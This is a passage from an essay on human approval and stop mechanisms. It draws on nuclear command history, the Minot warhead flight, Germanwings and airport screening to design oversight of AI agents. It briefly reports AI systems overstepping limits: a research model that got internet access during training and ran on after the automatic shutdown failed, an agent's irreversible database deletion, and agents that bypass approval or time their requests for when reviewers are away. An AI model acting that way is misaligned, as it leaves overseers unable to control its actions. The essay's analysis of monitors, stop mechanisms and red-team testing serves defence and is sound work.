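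The Air Force had a serious reason to reject Hering's question. If each crew judged the President's state of mind, carrying out a valid order would depend on the opinions of junior officers, and control would move from an elected civilian to the military. Deterrence might suffer too. But nobody above Hering had the job of checking the President's judgment either, so removing him left his question unanswered.

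Two heads of Strategic Command, one serving and one retired, later said that officers would disobey an illegal order. Blair gives several reasons to doubt this. The order reaches the crews directly, at the same moment as it reaches senior commanders, so a message from the commanders to stop would almost certainly arrive too late. The two heads didn't say that officers would refuse a terrible order that was legal, or explain which orders would be illegal. Military lawyers have already approved the existing war plans for certain circumstances. Military training also strongly emphasizes obedience to civilian leaders, and disobedience would weaken civilian control.

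Wellerstein expects that officers would somehow avoid carrying out an obviously deranged order. He worries more about a rash order that looks normal and is properly formatted and authenticated. He writes that relying on disobedience is "just hoping things will break in a way that would be convenient."

### Proposals for a second authorizer

On paper, the United States once had a second authorizer. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed that neither country would use atomic weapons against anyone else without the other's consent. The agreement lapsed after the war, and Truman refused to replace it. Later promises to allies were much weaker. A 1958 agreement with Britain made consultation depend on the circumstances, and in 1962 the United States and Britain told NATO that they would consult "if time permits". Such a promise binds the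 President very little, because the President decides whether time permits.

Most current proposals apply only to first use, meaning a nuclear strike that isn't a response to a nuclear attack. First use normally leaves more time for a second opinion. The main proposals, most of which Blair assesses, differ in who would have to agree.

Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, of Columbia University, would require the secretary of defense to confirm that the order came from the President and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. The first requirement would protect against a forged order, a growing danger as attackers get better at breaking into computer systems. The second would bring in a lawyer before the strike. But the attorney general could easily become a rubber stamp unless the government worked out firm legal guidelines in advance. It's also debatable whether Congress can dictate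 the chain of command to a commander-in-chief. And the President chooses both officials and can dismiss them, so they are less independent than two launch crews.

A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would instead prohibit a first strike unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorized nuclear use. Its supporters argue that using nuclear weapons amounts to going to war, a decision the Constitution gives to Congress. A President would also find it much harder to pressure Congress than two appointees. However, Congress might take too long to act if an enemy were about to launch. And if its approval had no expiry date, the President could still make a terrible decision weeks later, after the crisis had changed.

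Representative Adam Smith has proposed a simpler law that would ban any first use of nuclear weapons. A President who broke it could face impeachment. That might deter a President who weighs the consequences, but it wouldn't stop an order already on its way to the crews.

Blair would also require the secretary of defense to consult congressional leaders about nuclear war plans and tell them when those plans moved closer to use. This would alert people who could object early, and the vice president could consider whether the President was still fit for office. But this is only consultation, which the President could ignore.

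Officials have also improvised. During the Watergate scandal, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger reportedly told the Pentagon to check with them before carrying out any strange orders from President Nixon. The arrangement depended on two people deciding privately that the rules no longer applied. Blair thinks it may have been prudent, but he calls it unreliable and a bad precedent.

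I find the Betts and Waxman proposal the most practical of these, because it needs only two people and covers forged orders as well as bad ones. It would still be a procedural control unless the equipment blocked any order that lacked the second person's consent.

The case for a second authorizer is much weaker for retaliation, because Blair says a President might have six minutes or less to decide. Suppose each official could join the call in time 80% of the time, independently of the others. If two designated officials both had to agree, 36% of valid orders would fail because one or both didn't answer in time. If agreement from any one of three officials were enough, fewer than 1% would fail, but the President could then pick the most compliant of the three. Blair proposes giving the President more time to decide on retaliation by giving up the forces that have to launch quickly and relying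 on submarines, which can wait for months.

### When nobody can reach the President

Giving one person all the authority creates a weak point. After President Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the code card in a pocket, and the FBI later found the card in the trash.

President Eisenhower worried about a much worse loss of contact. In the 1950s the United States had little early warning of an attack and no quick way to get a nuclear order to its forces. Knight-Boyle describes how Eisenhower gave some commanders authority in advance. In April 1956 he let air defense forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 allowed certain commanders to respond to other major attacks if they had no time or no means to reach him.

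Eisenhower worked hard on those limits, but they had a flaw that any emergency rule can have: the commander who wanted to use the weapons also judged whether the attack was major and whether there was time to call. Kennedy left the instructions in place even though McGeorge Bundy warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate who faced "a substantial Russian military action" and couldn't reach the President could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

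Standing orders codenamed "Furtherance" called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack, even if China had nothing to do with the attack. At an October 1968 meeting on the orders, all of President Johnson's advisers present recommended changing them. Johnson removed automatic elements and told commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

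Later presidents withdrew the remaining advance authority. The last known case ended in 1992, when the commander of North American air defense lost the power to use low-yield weapons if repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders failed. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, says that officials gradually saw that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Stricter control had also become more practical because better warning and communications made it more likely that the President could answer in time.

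#### Submarines

Missile submarines kept the physical ability to launch without outside help longer than other forces did. A submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio, and the Navy feared that an enemy could disarm the fleet by destroying the few places that held the codes. A submarine at sea was also in little danger from the thieves and allied officers who had worried Congress in 1960. The Navy therefore relied on the crew. That was reasonable as far as theft was concerned, but it did not address Wiesner's third aim, preventing unauthorized use by American forces.

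The Pentagon eventually added the Trident Coded Control Device, so that a crew needs a code from outside the submarine to launch. Knight-Boyle writes that the Pentagon finished installing it in 1997, after which no crew could launch after losing contact. Her source for the date is a Pentagon report from February 1995, so 1997 may be the planned date.

According to Blair, if a submarine received a launch order without any earlier rise in alert, it would surface to confirm that the order was valid. Orders that fit the situation could go ahead quickly. Approvers of an agent's requests could likewise seek confirmation when a request has no visible connection to the task they set.

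### A door that kept the captain out

An emergency feature can also give too much power to the person who controls it. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the co-pilot alone in the cockpit. The co-pilot set the aircraft to descend and kept the door locked while the captain tried to get in. The plane hit a mountain in the French Alps about ten minutes later, killing all 150 people on board.

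Airlines strengthened their cockpit doors after the hijackings of 11 September 2001. A strong door could also shut out the rest of the crew if the pilots inside collapsed, so designers added an emergency code that crew members could enter from outside. If nobody inside responded, the door would unlock after a short delay. Designers also let a pilot inside refuse entry, because a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code.

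The cockpit door therefore unlocked after a timeout if nobody inside responded, but stayed locked if someone inside refused entry. This was right for both emergencies the designers had in mind, since an unconscious pilot can't refuse and a threatened one would. The design depended on the assumption that anyone who refused was protecting the aircraft. French investigators concluded that the door's resistance to intruders made it impossible to get into the cockpit before the crash.

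A second person in that cockpit would only have needed to open the door. Pilots who objected to the two-person rule that followed, because a flight attendant couldn't correct a pilot's flying, missed this part of its benefit.

Airlines argued that the rule gave hijackers more chances, because the cockpit door had to open more often and stay open longer while people changed places. The European regulator relaxed its advice in 2016 but told airlines to assess their own risks first, including how well they screened and supported their pilots. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017.

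It's hard to say whether they were right, because deliberate crashes by pilots and hijackings are both very rare and neither side had much data. But the decision returned those airlines to a design in which one person can shut out everyone else, and it made them rely more on screening, which had failed in this case.

### When nobody answers an agent's request

A company that requires a person's approval has to decide what happens if none comes. The system can refuse by default and keep waiting, or it can go ahead after a timeout.

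For most dangerous actions, refusing is clearly better. Deleting a database can usually wait a day, so wrongly blocking the deletion (a failure of "always") does little harm, while wrongly allowing it (a failure of "never") may do permanent damage. The generals faced the opposite situation, because a weapon that failed when needed could lose a war.

A timeout that approves unanswered requests also approves them when the approver is away. Someone who works 40 hours a week is away for 76% of the week, so with a one-hour timeout, most requests sent at random times would go through without anyone seeing them. Even a long timeout can expire over a weekend. If an agent requests a deletion at 7 p.m. on Friday, Railway's 48-hour delay ends at 7 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. Harmful actions that go through this way add to *b*, the share that bypass the check in the earlier formula.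 An agent might also learn from experience, without intending to deceive anyone, that its requests succeed more often at night.

Sometimes waiting does damage. Suppose a disk is filling up, the service will stop when it is full, and the agent wants to delete old files. If a wrong deletion would cost $100,000 and an outage $5,000, deleting them without waiting is better only if the chance of a wrong deletion is below 5%. In the earlier example, where the delay cost $50, the limit was 0.05%. A more expensive delay therefore justifies more risk, but the agent would still need very strong evidence that the files are useless.

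Usually the company can avoid the choice by approving a harmless stopgap in advance. The agent could add storage, or move the files somewhere people can restore them from, and the deletion can then wait for an answer. An agent that detects a break-in could disconnect a server without asking but leave wiping it to a person.

Timeouts are safest when a lack of response leads to a stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company handles the most serious alerts about models in training. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. But this is still a procedure, so it works only if someone carries it out.

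### Who may declare an emergency

Even a good default will sometimes be wrong, so many companies keep an emergency route around their normal approvals, often called "break-glass" access. An engineer who has to remove corrupted data at 3 a.m. can use it when the usual approver doesn't answer. If a company has no such route, its engineers may create a secret one, perhaps by sharing a password.

Eisenhower's instructions suggest the main rule, that the person who wants the action shouldn't be the only one to decide there is an emergency. This matters even more for an AI agent, which can misread a log or be fooled by an attacker's false warning, and then wrongly report that a service is about to fail. The agent should be able to raise the alarm, but a person has to open the emergency route, using a credential the agent can't read. A second on-call engineer is a better choice for this than the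 one who set the task.

The exception should also be narrow. It can cover one system for one hour and then expire automatically. Furtherance was almost the opposite, since a single event would have set off a response against two countries.

Companies can review emergency access the next day, whereas a review after a nuclear launch would have come too late to be useful. Someone who took no part should check whether the emergency was real, whether the usual approver was out of reach, and whether the engineer did only what was needed. Alerting several people as soon as someone opens the emergency route makes misuse harder to hide. Companies should also count how often people use the route, because if a third of production deletions go through it, the normal approval covers only the other two thirds, however strict it is.

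Punishing engineers every time they mistake a situation for an emergency would be unwise, because they would then hesitate in a real one. Repeated use of the emergency procedure for convenience should be treated differently, and often means that the normal approval process is too slow.

### Permission to start and power to stop

A person can control an AI system by authorizing it to start or by stopping it while it is running. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system built for the second kind of control. The system tracks the jobs that run models across the company's research computers and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

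*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how the system stops a job. A monitoring system, which can raise an alert or pause a job directly, sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The 35-second delay comes from a cache, a temporary store that lets the software reuse the result of a recent permission check. OpenAI is working to bring the delay close to zero.

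The stop is well placed in the software that runs the model, because every job has to go through that software. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, notes that the stop therefore works whether or not researchers built one into their own programs.

Control Room also blocks output by default. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no more output until it works again.

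The system is only partly a binding check. A job needs fresh approval from Control Room at least every 35 seconds or so, but software gives that approval, and jobs keep running if every employee is asleep. The system therefore passes the counterfactual test for refusal, because people can stop a job, but fails it for absence, because a job can run without their authorization.

A delay at any earlier step also delays the use of that power. On 20 September 2026, two months before OpenAI's account, one of the company's research models got limited internet access during training. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If this was a top-priority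 alert, the run continued for about five times as long as the 30-minute rule allowed.

A working 35-second stop, ordered when the person acknowledged the alert, would have cut the total from about 2 hours 48 minutes to less than 19 minutes. Nearly all of the remaining time would have been detection and decision. Halting a model's output doesn't undo a command it has already sent to another system.

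Monitoring is expensive too. OpenAI estimated in August that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it watches.

Stopping an AI system works well against harm that builds up over time, such as a training run that goes wrong or an agent that copies files for an hour. It is a poor defense against a single irreversible step, such as the PocketOS deletion, so steps like that need authorization beforehand. A missile launch is the extreme case, since nobody can call the missile back.

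OpenAI also uses permission to start, but for large decisions instead of single actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, so these documents are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

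The power to stop a job and the power to restart it should go to different people. A company can let many employees, and its monitoring software, stop a job, because a mistaken stop usually only wastes some computing time. Only a few people should be able to authorize a restart, after they know what went wrong, because a mistaken one can repeat the harm. Some jobs are dangerous to interrupt, though. Stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both incomplete, so the company has to work out in advance where such a job can safely pause.

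## Testing whether the check still works

When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, people noticed because the company needed it that day. Many failed checks are harder to notice. Harmful requests are rare, so a broken check usually leaves the same record as a working one that hasn't been needed yet.

Suppose a company's agents send 10,000 requests a year and 10 of them are harmful. An approver who refuses only those 10 approves 99.9% of requests, and one who never reads anything approves 100%. Few managers would notice the difference. Skipping the review saves time and does no harm 999 times in 1,000, so people come to believe it is safe. The Minuteman locks were reportedly set to eight zeros, and this also caused no visible trouble for years because no crew tried to launch without an order.

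### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The crew didn't know the warheads were there. The Air Force was supposed to remove the warheads before flying the missiles to Barksdale, twelve to a flight, on two racks called pylons.

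Staff at Minot had replaced one of the two pylons in the plan with another. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains that the change never reached the documents that crews worked from. These still listed the original pylon, and nobody had taken the warheads off it. Several people should have caught the mistake before takeoff:

| Who | Required check | What happened |
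|---|---|---|
| Storage crew | Verify every missile in the shelter before any other work starts | Didn't check properly |
| Convoy crew | Verify the payload before towing the pylon | Didn't check |
| Munitions control | Confirm the pylon's status before allowing the move | Gave permission without looking it up |
| Aircraft crew chief | Verify the payload before accepting the missiles | Didn't check |
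| Aircrew | Verify all twelve missiles | Checked one, on the pylon without warheads |

A separate crew attached the pylons to the aircraft, but its manuals required it only to confirm that the missiles were set to safe.

The payload check was easy. Major General Douglas Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads* describes it as shining a flashlight into a small window on each missile and reading the label inside. The storage crew had the shelter open for only 22 minutes before the pylon left, while the Defense Science Board says the initial check should take about 45 minutes. The pylon also had none of the signs that marked the other one as ready for the flight. The head of the maintenance bay told a supervisor by phone that her shop hadn't prepared it. The supervisor checked her warning against another schedule and a whiteboard,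 which repeated the original mistake, and let the move go ahead.

These checks were weaker than their number suggested because these groups, like Citibank's three reviewers, shared a mistaken belief. They all thought the missiles were harmless, so they all had the same reason not to look.

The missiles left storage on the morning of 29 August and spent the night on the flight line without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require. After the flight they sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. A Barksdale convoy crew then did its check properly and found the warheads. By then they had been missing for more than 36 hours without anyone noticing, as Senator Carl Levin pointed out at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (*Air Force Nuclear Security*, 2008). Raaberg agreed at the same hearing that about 25 people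 had failed to do something required of them.

Every safeguard at Minot that depended on someone looking failed, but the technical controls on use still worked. Raaberg found that the aircrew couldn't have armed or launched the missiles, although they could have dropped them in an emergency.

The checks had been weakening for years. The Defense Science Board found that crews had started connecting the trailer while the first check was still under way, to save time. Paper signs had replaced placards and orange cones. Some crew members didn't think that "verify" meant they had to look at the missile. Bomber units had also stopped signing for weapons by serial number each time they changed hands, although units with long-range missiles still did so. That signature would probably have exposed the mistake, because someone would have had to read the numbers.

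### Inspecting the mechanism

One way to find this kind of decay is to inspect the check itself. Since 1996, Minot's bomb wing had passed six nuclear safety and security inspections and earned high marks in four tests of its readiness for war, though it failed a joint inspection in 2003. Raaberg saw no clear sign in the inspection reports that the base was lax. The Defense Science Board blamed the inspections for missing the changes in procedure. A readiness inspection could involve just one aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reports that General Larry Welch, who led the board's inquiry, told senators the inspections' scope was "too thin".

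One small test did give a warning. On 25 June 2007 a two-person crew at Minot failed an unannounced evaluation of how it opened a storage shelter and checked the missiles. The sergeant on that crew had the same role on the day the warheads left. A surprise test of an ordinary task is probably a better guide to daily practice than an inspection that everyone has prepared for, although it's easy to pick out one failure with hindsight, and Raaberg calls this one only a "sliver of a trend".

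Adding inspections may not help. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reports that a later review by the same board recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units.

An inspector learns more by testing a safeguard than by asking whether it exists. In 2012 and 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. The NSA responded with 40 security measures, including two-person access to its data centers and machine rooms. In June 2015 it told Congress it had completed 34 of them.

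The Defense Department's inspector general then examined seven of the measures at four sites. The resulting audit, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016; redacted copy published by the National Security Archive), concluded that the NSA had only partly put two-person access in place. The agency followed consistent procedures for deciding who could enter the rooms. But at three of the four sites the auditors found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment inside, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys.

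Of the other six measures, two worked, one was partly in place and three were not effective. For example, the NSA had aimed to reduce the number of people with privileged access but had not done so. These findings don't strictly contradict what the NSA told Congress, since it still had six measures to finish. But the inspector general also found that the NSA had no strategy for determining whether a measure was complete, so its count of 34 was weak evidence.

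For an AI agent, the equivalent is to run the counterfactual test from the agent's own account, against a harmless target. Given the unlocked racks, it also seems worth testing what lies behind the approval screen, such as other accounts and interfaces that reach the same database. A company should repeat the inspection whenever it changes the agent's model, tools or permissions, because any of these changes can open a new route around approval. A good result shows that the routes someone tried are closed, but not whether the approver reads the requests.

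### Exercises

An exercise tests people and equipment together. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes how US Strategic Command wants the armed services to test nuclear weapon systems. Where possible, a test flight begins with a practice launch order. The crew must receive, decode and authenticate the order, and operate any permissive action link, within the time allowed. The services use the results to estimate how likely crews are to receive a valid order and carry it out.

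They also have to test the weapons often enough each year to detect a specified drop in reliability or accuracy from the year before. Companies could benefit from copying this requirement, because a single test shows only how well a check works on one day, and they would need to repeat it at the same difficulty to detect decay.

Strategic Command's estimate of crew performance covers only valid orders, which is the "always" half of the always/never rule. A crew that would also obey a forged order could still get a perfect score. Hayes similarly worries that the command's planning figures, which assume the order is genuine, may give commanders false confidence. A company would make the same mistake if it tested only how quickly its approvers respond to legitimate requests.

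Other exercises test the "never" half. The Department of Defense stages mock attacks, which it calls force-on-force exercises, to see whether its security policies would keep intruders away from nuclear weapons. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a team that tries to get an unauthorized action through the whole authorization process, including the people in it.

Exercises can also lapse because busy organizations postpone them. The Barksdale wing, whose aircrew skipped the payload check, was supposed to prepare at least 40 bombers for nuclear war twice a year. Over three years it prepared about 60 aircraft, when the minimum would have been almost 200. This doesn't prove that lack of practice caused the crew's mistake. But a canceled exercise is never recorded as a failure, so someone has to count how many take place.

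### Planting false threats

Airport screeners have the same problem as approvers. Almost every bag they look at is harmless, and people are more likely to miss rare things. Many airports therefore use software that adds an old X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was false, and the screener looks at the bag again without the added image. These false threats make threats less rare, give screeners feedback and let airports measure how many they catch.

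Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The system aimed to add a threat image to 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran almost 1,200 covert tests by sending people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items. Screeners caught 79% of the items.

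Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of catching the real item in the covert tests. This is good evidence that the planted images measure a relevant skill, although an earlier study found this link in one dataset but not in another. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a screener who catches 90% of planted threats will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones.

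Telling good screeners from weaker ones with a reliability of 0.7 took about 100 images per screener. At that reliability, 70% of the variation in their scores reflects real differences and the rest is chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the individual, which required 214 images on average.

The average score rose over the four years, and by the end so many screeners scored near the top that a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images. The screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognize the images, and the data can't separate the two. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, which may have been too few.

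Planted images can also lead screeners who see no other threats to assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted image. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to keep running covert tests.

A company can test its approvers in a similar way, by planting requests for harmful actions that can't take effect. Anthropic's swapped-prompt study did this once, with paid testers, but a company has to keep testing to notice decay. Someone other than the approvers should write the requests, and they should look like the agent's normal ones. It's safest to aim them at a decoy, such as an empty database, so that a mistaken approval does no damage even if the software that should intercept the request fails.

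### What to record about an approval process

Four measures cover most of what a company needs to know, and each has a blind spot.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Whether approvers ever say no, and whether that changes | Whether they refuse the right requests |
| Time per decision | That a decision was too fast for a real review | That a slow decision was careful |
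| Catch rate on planted requests | How often approvers refuse harmful requests like the planted ones | How they handle kinds of harm that nobody planted |
| Actions without a matching approval | That some actions go around the check | Bypasses that leave no record, and harmful actions that the rules treat as routine |

A high approval rate alone proves nothing about whether the check works if most requests are harmless, and a lower rate proves little more. Suppose two approvers each handle 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and each refuses 2% of the harmless ones for reasons such as bad timing. If one also refuses 9 of the harmful requests and the other only 1, they make about 209 and 201 refusals. Chance variation in the harmless refusals would easily hide that difference. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, because it may mean that approvers have stopped reading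 requests or that the agent has started asking for something new.

The time a check takes is more useful for spotting a bad check than for confirming a good one. A doctor can't review a claim in 1.2 seconds, and a crew couldn't properly check a shelter full of missiles in 22 minutes. The base's security log recorded when the shelter opened, so there was evidence of a skipped check before the plane took off. But in the Magentic-UI studies, people who accepted an agent's wrong answers took about as long as those who caught them.

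Of the four measures, only the catch rate directly estimates *d*, the share of harmful requests that approvers refuse. Because an approver who refuses everything gets a perfect score, the catch rate needs to be paired with an estimate of how often the approver blocks useful work. Nearly all real requests are harmless, so a colleague can make that estimate by reviewing a sample of the approver's refusals of real requests.

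The company compares its approvals with the records of the system that carries out the actions, to find any action without a matching approval. It shouldn't rely on the agent's own account, and each approval has to match the exact action. At Minot, the tracking software listed warheads on that pylon the whole time, so anyone who had checked the planned move against the software could have stopped the flight.

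If 10,000 recorded actions all have approvals, the true rate of unapproved actions is probably below 0.03%. This estimate uses a rule of thumb for 95% confidence, dividing three by the number of cases. But it applies to ordinary actions, while *b* is the share of harmful actions that bypass the check. An agent looking for a way around an obstacle is more likely than usual to take an unrecorded route.

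### How many planted requests are enough

A company can learn very little about its catch rate from a year of real traffic. Suppose the company with 10 harmful requests a year knows which ones they were and finds that its approvers refused 7. The best estimate of the catch rate is 70%, but the 95% interval, the range of true rates compatible with that result, runs from about 40% to 89%. Its approvers could be missing most harmful requests or only about one in ten. In practice the company knows even less, because a harmful request that someone approved looks like any other until the damage appears.

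Now suppose the company plants 200 harmful requests over the year and its approvers catch 150. The estimate and its margin of error are:

75% ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 75% ± 6 percentage points

The interval is therefore roughly 69% to 81%. If the planted requests resemble the real ones, approvers will let through two or three of the 10 real harmful requests that reach them each year. The 200 planted requests add only 2% to the traffic. To halve the margin of error, the company would need 800 planted requests.

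Even 200 planted requests may be too few to detect a gradual decline. If the true catch rate fell from 75% to 65% the next year, another 200 would reveal a statistically significant drop only about 60% of the time. A fall to 55% would almost certainly show up. The company can improve its chances by tracking the catch rate over several years, as long as the requests stay about equally difficult.

The interval also accounts only for chance, not for a poor choice of planted requests. Suppose half of the 200 requests were obvious and half were subtle, and approvers caught 95 of the obvious ones and 55 of the subtle ones. The overall rate is still 75%. But if most real harmful requests are subtle, the rate that matters is about 55%, well below the bottom of the interval. The company should report the two groups separately and, like the airport, make some tests as realistic as it safely can.

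Two hundred requests are enough to judge the process but not each approver. Split among 20 approvers, they come to 10 each, far fewer than the 100 or so needed for even a rough comparison of airport screeners. With so few, an approver who caught six and one who caught nine may be equally careful.
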